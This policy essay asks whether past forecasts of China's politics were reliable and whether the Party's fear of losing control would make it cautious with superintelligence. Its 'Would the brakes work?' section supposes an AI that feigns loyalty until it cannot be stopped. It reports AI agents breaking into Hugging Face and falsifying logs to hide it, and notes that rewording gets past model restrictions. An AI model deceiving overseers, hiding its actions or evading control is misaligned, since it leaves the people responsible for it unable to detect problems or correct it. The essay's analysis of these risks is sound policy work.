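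Forecasts are more reliable where a government has stated a goal for a long time and is deterred mainly by the losses it would suffer in pursuing it. In Taiwan's case, the Party has promised unification since 1949, has prepared its forces for an invasion and has never ruled out using them, so a decisive lead in AI would make an attack, or a surrender under threat, much more likely. Some similar evidence exists for the South China Sea. For countries whose territory the Party has never claimed, a forecast of Chinese rule has to assume that greater power would create a new ambition.

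## How well have outsiders predicted China's political course?

Many older forecasts about China can now be checked, unlike forecasts of what the Party would do with superintelligence. Some of the best known were that China would become freer as it grew richer. In 1996 Henry Rowen, a professor at Stanford University, named a year in which China would become a democracy. Rowen (2001), in *The Growth of Freedoms in China*, made this easier to test by predicting that Freedom House would rate the country at least "Partly Free" by then. President Bill Clinton made a similar case when he asked Congress to normalise trade with China, which was about to join the World Trade Organization (WTO). Clinton (2000), in *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, said that liberty would spread "by cell phone and cable modem", and joked about Chinese efforts to control the internet.

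Other forecasters expected the Party to fall. Chang (2001) drew on his years as an American lawyer in Shanghai to argue in *The Coming Collapse of China* that economic problems would soon bring down the state. Shambaugh's *The Coming Chinese Crackup* (2015) carried more weight because he was a respected scholar of the Party at George Washington University.

Two writers thought the Party might well stay in power. Nathan (2003), in *Authoritarian Resilience*, asked why it had recovered so well from the crisis of 1989. The journalist James Mann warned in his 2007 book *The China Fantasy* that China might grow rich and stay authoritarian. He summarised the argument in *The three futures of China*, published in the Los Angeles Times in February 2007.

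| Forecast | In the forecaster's words | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rowen, autumn 1996 | Democracy "around the year 2015" | Freedom House still rates China "Not Free" |
| Clinton, 8 March 2000 | Controlling the internet is "like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall" | The internet spread, but the state censors it effectively |
| Chang, 2001 | "Beijing has about five years to put things right" | The Party has ruled for another 25 years |
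| Nathan, January 2003 | A regime "that appears increasingly stable" | The Party survived, but Xi overturned much of what Nathan thought kept it stable |
| Mann, February 2007 | The one-party system "will endure far into the future" | Right so far |
| Shambaugh, 6 March 2015 | "The endgame of Chinese communist rule has now begun" | No collapse after eleven years, but he gave no date |

### Why most of them were wrong

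Rowen relied on modernisation theory, the idea that economic growth makes countries more democratic because richer people are better educated and want more say in how they are governed. He found that in 1998, excluding countries that lived off oil and other raw materials, all 31 countries with incomes above $7,500 a head were at least Partly Free. He expected China to reach that income by 2020 if income per person grew by 4.5 per cent a year, so he postponed his forecast from 2015 to 2020. In 2007, his paper *When will the Chinese people be free?* returned to 2015 for "Partly Free" and added that China would be "Free" by 2025. China's income grew much faster than 4.5 per cent a year and passed the threshold early, but the country did not become Partly Free.

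The link between wealth and freedom was real, but it had more than one possible explanation. Rowen cited the political scientist Adam Przeworski, who had found that democracies almost never collapse once they are rich. That would eventually leave most rich countries democratic even if getting rich made dictatorships no more likely to become democratic. Suppose that one dictatorship in five becomes a democracy each decade, whatever its income, that one poor democracy in five collapses each decade, and that rich democracies never collapse. In the long run about half the poor countries and nearly all the rich ones will be democracies, yet a dictatorship that has just become rich would have only a 36 per cent chance of becoming democratic within twenty years. Rowen acknowledged the objection that no strong theory explained the link, but thought the pattern itself was strong enough.

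Minxin Pei, whose work on Chinese surveillance stresses how much labour it takes, also judged from China's income that it was in a "zone of democratic transition", according to the Asian Century Institute's *China's democratic future?* (2014).

Clinton's argument was more specific than Rowen's. He said that the Chinese state had once been nearly everyone's employer, landlord and shopkeeper, and that it would have fewer ways to control people as they left state firms. The state did lose these controls, but it found others. By 2007 China had about 140 million internet users and some 30,000 internet police, according to Seminar's *Can China become a democracy?*, and blogging services were blocking words such as "democracy". Clinton also expected mobile phones to spread liberty, but police in Xinjiang later used them to track people.

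Chang seems to have predicted the opposite of Rowen, but both believed that one-party rule could not survive in an open economy. As China opened up, Chang wrote, "the centrally directed system has to fail". He pointed to insolvent state banks, growing deficits, mass layoffs, the shock of joining the WTO and a risky change of leaders due in 2002. Most of these problems were real, but the government put $45 billion into two of the big banks at the end of 2003, exports boomed after China joined the WTO, and the leaders changed on schedule. Chang admitted that his prediction had been wrong in a December 2011 article quoted in Sinocism's *China Readings for December 30th*. He then moved the predicted collapse to 2012 and told readers to "bet on it", according to The National's *Don't write off China's ruling party just yet*.

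Shambaugh also thought the political system was holding the economy back. He wrote that China would "never become an innovative society" unless it relaxed its controls, which is hard to maintain now that Chinese companies build some of the world's best AI models. The other signs of decline he cited included rich people moving abroad, corruption, and officials repeating slogans they plainly didn't believe. He also saw the crackdown under Xi as a symptom of "deep anxiety and insecurity". He may have been right about that, but he took insecurity as a sign that the Party would soon fall, and it has often felt insecure without being close to falling.

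People who expected a collapse also said too little about who would replace the Party. Wu (2002), a sociologist who reviewed Chang's book, thought the dictatorship would continue because people had no way out of it, and summed this up as "no alternative, no collapse". Nathan added that the state gave people ways to complain that did not threaten it, such as writing to complaints offices or suing government agencies. Plaintiffs won or favourably settled between 27 and 40 per cent of these lawsuits. These channels handled people one at a time and directed their anger at local officials instead of the central leadership.

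Mann thought that the hopeful forecasts had also lasted because they were useful. In the 1970s and 1980s, they helped American officials justify working with China against the Soviet Union. After the killings of 1989, companies used them to defend doing business in China. People who profit from a forecast may be right, but they have less reason to check it, and this also applies to the companies that now promote the idea of an AI race.

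### Right, and right for the right reasons

Mann did best of the six. He noted that China was a one-party state and asked what would change it. He thought that the urban middle class had more reason to protect the system than to overthrow it, and that nobody had explained why the Party's leaders would give up power. Ten years later, Nathan wrote in The New York Review of Books that Mann's prediction had "turned out to be true".

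That verdict was slightly early. Axios' *Jim Mann details why "engagement" with China failed* (2018) quotes the book's central question, which concerns a one-party China "twenty-five or thirty years from now", meaning 2032 to 2037. Mann also imagined a government that repressed dissent "much as it does today", but repression has become considerably harsher. He called continued one-party rule only "perhaps the most likely" of three possible futures.

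Nathan was right that the Party could last, but his main reason has not held up well. He admitted that he had once expected the regime to fall. He changed his mind partly because of the handover from Jiang Zemin to Hu Jintao, then under way, which he called the most orderly in the history of the People's Republic. Jiang had completed his time in office and was leaving, the army had stayed out of the handover, and no leader was strong enough to force his choices on the rest. Nathan thought the lack of a supreme leader made the new rules "self-reinforcing". Xi Jinping later became a dominant leader, removed the presidential term limit, and in 2022 took a third term as head of the Party with no obvious successor. The Party has survived despite losing much of what Nathan believed kept it stable.

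Bruce Gilley was less impressed by the new rules. In the same issue of the journal, his *China's Changing of the Guard* (2003) argued that China's political institutions remained far weaker than a modernising country needed. He was closer to the truth about the rules, but Nathan was more accurate about the regime's resilience. Nathan later became less sure. Nathan (2009) wrote that the Party's resilience "still surprises us", and *The Chinese Political Order* quotes him as saying later that most observers thought this resilience was "approaching its limits".

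### What was engagement supposed to achieve?

For decades, American governments of both parties pursued engagement, a policy of trade and diplomatic contact with China. Campbell and Ratner (2018), in *The China Reckoning*, argue that this policy rested on a failed forecast. In their view, Americans across the political spectrum expected too much of China's economy, domestic politics and behaviour abroad. Both had worked on Asia policy under Barack Obama, and they include people like themselves in the criticism. *From Engagement to Rivalry* (2018) identifies two main assumptions behind the policy: that China would become more liberal, and that shared interests would lead the two countries to cooperate.

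Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, disputes this history in *Failure of Engagement* (2019). He argues that liberalisation was seldom the main aim of engagement, and that critics have simplified what its supporters in government claimed. WITA's *Matters of Record* supports him, citing his finding that Clinton's officials usually qualified what they said about democratic change. A column in The Japan Times (2019) replied that American presidents did expect engagement to make China freer.

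Clinton's speeches support both sides. A week before he joked about Jell-O, he asked whether Americans knew what China would be like in 20 years and answered, "Of course we don't" (Clinton (2000), in *President Clinton March 1 Remarks on China WTO/NTR Debate*). In the Jell-O speech, he said that joining the WTO did not guarantee political reform, but also that economic innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand". In 1997, he had compared change in China to the fall of the Berlin Wall. He seems to have been fairly sure that China would become freer, but unsure how soon.

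The policy could have been sensible even if the forecast failed. Clinton's most careful claim was that WTO membership would do more to move China in the right direction "than rejection would". Johnston complains that critics ignore other plausible ways history could have gone. We can't know how China would have developed outside the WTO. It might have been poorer and militarily weaker, but it might also have been just as repressive and more hostile.

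Some defences of engagement go too far the other way. The National Interest's *Engagement With China Has Not Failed* says that the policy "just hasn't succeeded yet", but no outcome could prove this wrong unless its defenders say when it should succeed. Shambaugh's endgame has the same problem because he gave no date for it. Wang Jisi (2018), a Chinese scholar of international relations, observed in *Did America Get China Wrong?* that Americans had often made the mistake of believing they could change another country to their liking, then felt frustrated when they couldn't.

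### Are these forecasts typical?

Six famous forecasts are a poor sample of what experts believed, because predicting that China would stay much the same for another five years rarely made anyone famous. People remember Chang largely because he was so wrong, and Mann partly because he was right when many politicians were saying otherwise. Chang wrote in 2001 that "the consensus in the world today" was that the regime would survive (Chang, in *Chang's Reply*). According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, most China watchers were sceptical of Shambaugh's essay too. Ordinary experts may therefore have done better than the famous ones, at least since 2001. This was less true in the 1990s, when many China specialists expected the Party to fall, according to Nathan.

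The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this problem by collecting forecasts before anyone knew which would become famous. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics to make predictions. Typically, they estimated the probabilities that something would stay the same, increase or decrease. On average, the experts did little better than someone who gave all three outcomes equal chances, and worse than simple statistical rules that projected recent trends. About 15 per cent of the things they considered impossible or nearly impossible happened. Experts whom journalists often quoted tended to be less accurate than obscure ones, and people who explained most events with one big idea did worse than those who drew on several.

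Accuracy also fell as forecasts reached further ahead. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that the experts had done best on questions about the following year and were close to chance on events three to five years away. Rowen's first forecast was for 19 years ahead. But some subjects change slowly enough to be more predictable. In a 2023 study by Tetlock and colleagues of forecasts covering up to 25 years, specialists did better than non-specialists at judging which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not which countries' borders would change.

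Whether the Party stays in power looks like one of the slower-changing subjects. Since 1949, anyone who predicted every January that it would still be ruling China in December would have been right every time. This gives some support to race proponents, who expect one-party rule to continue. But the same method would have worked in the Soviet Union for about seventy years before it failed, so the record doesn't show that the Party's rule is permanent. It also doesn't show how harshly the Party will govern.

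### From Mao to Deng to Xi

Predictions of how the Party would govern have a much worse record, because its leaders have changed course sharply. In the summer of 1976, Mao was still in charge, farmers worked in communes, and universities chose students by political background instead of entrance exams. Deng Xiaoping had lost all his posts that April. Mao died in September, and by the end of 1978 Deng was the most powerful man in China. He restored university entrance exams, let farming families work their own plots, and opened zones for foreign companies. A forecast for 1986 based on the Party's conduct in 1976 would have got most of this wrong, including who would be in charge.

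A forecast from the 2000s would have erred in the other direction, by expecting reform to continue. Shambaugh writes that between 2000 and 2008 Jiang and Hu experimented with multi-candidate elections for local Party posts, made the Politburo's work more transparent and enforced retirement rules. Nathan thought in 2003 that the Party was gradually leaving more decisions to the government, the courts and company managers, as the reformist leader Zhao Ziyang had proposed in 1987. By Shambaugh's count, all but one of the political reforms of the 2000s had been undone by 2015. Xi openly rejected the separation of Party and government in 2017.

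Knowing who would lead China didn't help forecasters much either. In January 2013, two months after Xi took over the Party, the New York Times columnist Nicholas Kristof predicted some political easing. He also expected Xi to free Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel laureate, but Liu died in custody in 2017. In 2015, Shambaugh correctly dismissed the idea that Xi would become more liberal later in his rule.

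For a long time, the next leader was also hard to predict. According to Nathan, Mao and Deng each chose three successors. One of Mao's died in prison, another died in a plane crash while fleeing the country, and Deng pushed out the third. Deng then removed his own first two choices, and only his third, Jiang, kept his position.

The record therefore counts equally against confident forecasts that the Party will always be as repressive as it is now and that a future leader will relax control. Someone who predicted in 1976 that repression would never ease would have had stronger evidence than there is today, but would have looked badly wrong within a few years. The change from Mao to Deng made China freer, and the change from Hu to Xi made it less free. People who expected growth, trade or the internet to determine China's political direction were mistaken.

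None of these leaders allowed an organised opposition party, gave up the Party's command of the army or dropped the claim to Taiwan. Forecasts based on present conduct are more reliable for policies like these, which have survived several changes of leader, than for the surveillance and mass detention that grew under one leader. The ban on opposition parties is therefore a better guide to what a future leader would do than the camps in Xinjiang, even though the camps are much more shocking.

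### Would superintelligence make the present a better guide?

Most of these forecasts failed over periods of a decade or more. If superintelligence arrived in a year or two, the Party's present conduct would be a far better guide to its first decisions about the technology than its conduct in 1976 or 2003 was to its course a decade or more later. Xi is 73, and the next Party congress, when any change of leadership would usually happen, is due in autumn 2027.

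A rough calculation shows how much it matters how far ahead a forecast looks. If we count 1978, 1989 and 2012 as the years in which the Party changed direction most sharply, there have been three such changes in the 77 years since 1949, or about 4 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of no such change is about 92 per cent over two years, 68 per cent over ten and 31 per cent over thirty. Three events are too few for a reliable estimate, and including Mao's upheavals, such as the Cultural Revolution, would make the rate higher. But even at a much higher rate, a two-year forecast of no sharp change would be reasonably reliable.

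The calculation assumes that superintelligence would not itself change China's political course, but it might well do so. In 2000, Clinton knew how the Chinese state controlled people and could see that its old methods were weakening, but he misjudged what the internet would let it do. Race proponents expect superintelligence to change what the state can do far more than the internet did. They could make the same mistake about the result, even if they understand the present Party perfectly.

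Superintelligence might also entrench the current leaders. Two of the three changes of direction followed a change of leader, so a leader nobody could remove might be easier to predict. If AI also led to medicine that kept him alive and healthy for many more decades, the usual reason for a change of direction would be gone. China's present conduct might then be a good guide to its future conduct for a very long time.

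This would not make the leader wholly predictable. Deng oversaw both the relaxation of the 1980s and the crackdown of 1989. Hu allowed modest reforms in the 2000s but, according to Shambaugh, began to tighten control in 2009. Old age, illness or a scare could also change Xi's mind.

A more basic problem is that this argument assumes superintelligence would make the current leaders impossible to remove, which is very close to the permanence prediction. Race proponents can reasonably say that if that prediction is right, Xi's record becomes much more relevant to how China would be governed afterwards. But they can't use his record to show that his rule would be permanent.

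## Would leaders who fear losing control be more careful with AI?

The Party's preoccupation with control might make it slower and more careful with AI than its rivals. A superintelligence might not obey anyone, and leaders who see danger in an independent church have an obvious reason not to build a machine that could outwit them. Race proponents treat the same preoccupation, which makes the Party dangerous to its critics, as a reason to keep superintelligence out of its hands.

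Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, made a version of this argument in a May 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He cited a speech at Davos that January by Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier in charge of cybersecurity, who said, in Shih's summary, that China should invest in AI but couldn't go all out before it knew what the brakes were. Shih thinks China's leaders want a way to stop everything because they are very afraid that someone, perhaps even inside the Party, will use AI to take power from them. He contrasts this with America, where most companies try to reach human-level AI as soon as possible.

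Shih expects the Party to assign people in government agencies and companies to stop AI if necessary. He is "all but certain" that a person or team at DeepSeek's headquarters can already shut down its AI, because every major Chinese internet company has such a team. He offers no direct evidence about DeepSeek.

Leaders who cared only about their own power would still want to stop an AI that threatened it, so the argument doesn't require the Party to be benevolent. It could even be a reason to prefer a Chinese lead, if AI is much more likely to escape control than to obey. Shih doesn't claim this, and he expects the government to invest heavily in AI and help DeepSeek get chips. Patel also pointed out that Chinese leaders had so far been enthusiastic about more capable AI. After DeepSeek's success, officials encouraged big technology companies to adopt its models, and Xi met its founder, Liang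 Wenfeng.

### What Chinese officials have said and done

Chinese leaders often say that AI must stay under control. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early warning and emergency response systems. Wang Yi, the foreign minister, said in October 2026 that AI development must remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Ding's comparison of AI controls to brakes is ambiguous, since a driver with good brakes can safely go faster. Such statements are easy to make and help China look responsible to other governments. Xi's remarks to the Politburo are somewhat better evidence of concern, because he was telling officials what to work on.

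In September 2024 an official Chinese standards committee published an AI safety framework that warned of systems acquiring resources, copying themselves and trying to seize control from humans. A second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Concern about political content can't explain these passages, but they may reflect the views of the experts who drafted them more than those of China's leaders. The framework is also voluntary. China's binding rules for generative AI mainly cover services offered to the public, so a company could train a dangerous model for internal use without falling under them.

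The Chinese state can stop a company. In 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant, the Alibaba affiliate, and in 2021 a state-backed firm took a 1 per cent stake in a major subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, along with a board seat. In 2026 Beijing blocked Meta's purchase of a Chinese-founded AI agent tool, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. But the government had reasons for these interventions other than fear of losing control of AI, including financial risk, control of the media and keeping technology out of American hands. There is no well-documented case of Chinese officials stopping a company from training a model because they feared it would escape control.

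Rulings that protect workers from AI may slow its adoption a little. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised the case of a man whose employer had automated his job collecting map data. Arbitrators found his dismissal illegal because the company had chosen to adopt AI, so it couldn't blame circumstances beyond its control. A court in Hangzhou later reached a similar decision. If employers can't easily replace workers, they have less reason to buy AI, and its developers earn less. But employment policy explains the rulings better than fear of AI. Young people in China have struggled to find work for years, and Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told AFP that youth employment could be a topic for AI talks with America. The rulings also don't limit how capable a model can be.

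China's reluctance to buy Nvidia's H200 chips looks more like deliberate slowness. China is behind in AI, and the H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that the United States lets it buy. But Bessent said in November 2026 that there had been few orders, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators also expect American restrictions to push the country's companies towards self-sufficiency.

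Self-reliance may slow Chinese AI for now, whatever the motive. But when Washington moved that same month to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in overseas data centres, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the latest American curbs, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The Chinese government would have had little reason to object if it wanted its developers to slow down.

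Investment figures are also hard to interpret. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2025 at about $286 billion in the United States and $12 billion in China. The Chinese government spends heavily too, but even a high estimate of $56 billion for that year would bring the Chinese total to less than a quarter of American private investment. This comparison is rough because the estimates count different kinds of spending. Caution could explain the gap, but so could a lack of money and opportunity. In *Shooting the Suns*, published in The Ideas Letter, Nicholas Bequelin of Yale Law School points to China's smaller capital markets, poorer consumers and limited access to Western markets and advanced chips. In January 2025 the Chinese state set up a fund of about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion, to invest in AI, which doesn't suggest that it wanted to hold back AI development.

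### Is China trying to build superintelligence?

China's official plans are mostly about using AI throughout the economy. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 covers science, manufacturing, consumer services and government. It aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. These targets show that China's leaders want AI to spread quickly, whatever they think about superintelligence.

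Bequelin argues that American elites are fixated on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, while China focuses on putting AI to use. He says that the Chinese word for "general" in this phrase, *tongyong*, suggests wide use. When the Politburo called for developing "general" AI in April 2023, it may therefore have meant versatile software rather than AGI.

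Others think China has the larger ambition. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an American programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach general AI first. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University have described state-backed research in Wuhan that seeks general AI through routes other than larger language models, such as letting AI learn from the physical world. This is good evidence that officials support such research, but it doesn't show that Xi has made superintelligence a national goal.

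China could build superintelligence without its leaders ever having decided to, because they fund and encourage companies that are trying. DeepSeek says it wants to build general AI, and Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that superintelligence was the ultimate aim. Alibaba had already planned to spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud computing over three years. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, describes Chinese developers as "doggedly in pursuit" of American ones in a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*. He thinks they could follow closely if an American company reached superintelligence.

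Bequelin thinks the Party sees AI as an instrument rather than an uncontrollable force, which also creates a problem for Shih's argument. Leaders who think this way would guard against people who might misuse AI, which is most of what Shih describes, but they might take few precautions against the AI itself.

### Talks with the United States

If Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI, they have a reason to cooperate with the United States, the only other country that leads in it. The two governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next American president, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

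Xi and President Donald Trump agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue. In September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced that they would meet again by the end of November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". Trump uses the term for AI in general, so the American wording doesn't mean that the talks are about superintelligence in the usual sense. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

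Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, both governments would first have to make AI companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on which ones to tell each other about. The details were still unsettled on 19 November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

That day Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen. Xi urged the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, while Trump said in a speech that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of it. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither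 government has explained how anyone would check compliance. It is unclear whether the formal talks due in November took place.

Beijing may also want the dialogue for reasons unrelated to safety. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, trade negotiators mainly coordinate the AI talks, which will probably lean towards trade issues such as export controls. Beijing could use talk of shared risks to ask for better chips. But the possible topics Bessent has named include AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. These would threaten the Party too, so it could want both safety and chips. Beijing's willingness to talk is modest evidence of concern, but it hasn't agreed to slow down.

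### Would the brakes work?

When Patel asked what would make someone at DeepSeek shut down an AI, Shih's example was AI producing material about Falun Gong faster than censors could control it. That would be easy to notice, but a superintelligence with aims of its own might never write anything subversive, because it would do better to seem loyal until nobody could stop it. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide what they were doing by falsifying logs. An official able to shut the agents down would first have had to realize that the logs were false to know there was a reason to act.

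Chinese companies' experience with political censorship is of limited help in keeping a superintelligent AI under control. A tester can ask a model about Tiananmen Square and read the answer, and even then, rewording a request often gets past the restrictions. Nobody can safely test whether a system far more capable than its testers would still obey once it could successfully resist them. Censorship and control both involve training a model and looking for ways it might misbehave, but a model can learn to give answers its testers approve of without adopting their goals.

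The warning also has to reach someone with the power to act. In December 2019 Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, told colleagues about a dangerous new illness, and the police reprimanded him for spreading rumours. The city's health authority then reported no new cases for more than a week in January. The central government had the power to lock down a city of 11 million people almost overnight, and did so once it decided to act, but local officials had delayed the warning that would have prompted it.

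A government that readily stops dangerous AI projects may still stop fewer of them than a less decisive government with better information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one government hears about 40 per cent of dangerous projects and stops 90 per cent of those, or 36 per cent of the total. Another hears about 80 per cent, because employees can speak to the press, and stops half of those, or 40 per cent of the total.

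Officials' caution depends on what their superiors punish. Fear of punishment probably makes Chinese companies censor too much, but it could make an engineer too slow to halt a flagship AI project, because his superiors could blame him for letting America pull ahead. Beijing could change this by punishing people who hide AI accidents and protecting those who raise false alarms, but it would have to do so before a serious accident.

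Fear of falling behind could also outweigh Chinese leaders' caution. Bequelin writes that the 1991 Gulf War showed them that their army was decades behind America's, and that Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance added to the push for technological independence. In both cases, insecurity made the Party develop technology faster. If its leaders believed that America was about to build superintelligence, they might consider delay more dangerous than an AI they didn't fully control. The army already has a reason to hurry. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the army wants AI to speed up military decisions so that it can act before its enemies.

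China also gives up fairly little by being cautious now. American companies are ahead, so they will probably meet the worst problems first, and Chinese developers can learn from them. Nothing the Party has done so far shows whether it would stop at a danger that nobody else had reached.

The Chinese government lets companies release some of their best models with open weights, even though no official can recall a model once people have downloaded it. This suggests that the government doesn't insist on being able to stop every AI system. Perhaps it thinks today's models are harmless enough to release and would forbid the release of more dangerous ones. But for now it seems to value foreign users and influence more than the ability to shut these models down.

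### Caution in building AI and restraint in using it

Even if Shih is right, the leaders he describes want AI that obeys them, and race proponents fear that they will get it. Suppose that a careless Chinese project to build superintelligence had a 50 per cent chance of losing control of it, and a careful one only 20 per cent. Care would make a catastrophe less likely, but it would also raise the chance that the Party ended up with an obedient superintelligence from 50 to 80 per cent.

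"Human control" can mean control by any human. Drones that fired on protesters on Xi's orders would be under human control and would satisfy the military understanding that Bessent described. The Party can therefore sincerely want to keep AI under control and still plan to use it against its critics.

If caution also slowed China's AI development, the Party would be less likely to reach superintelligence first, and American developers could take more time over safety without losing their lead. That would weaken the case for racing, but only if the developers could tell that China was going slowly.
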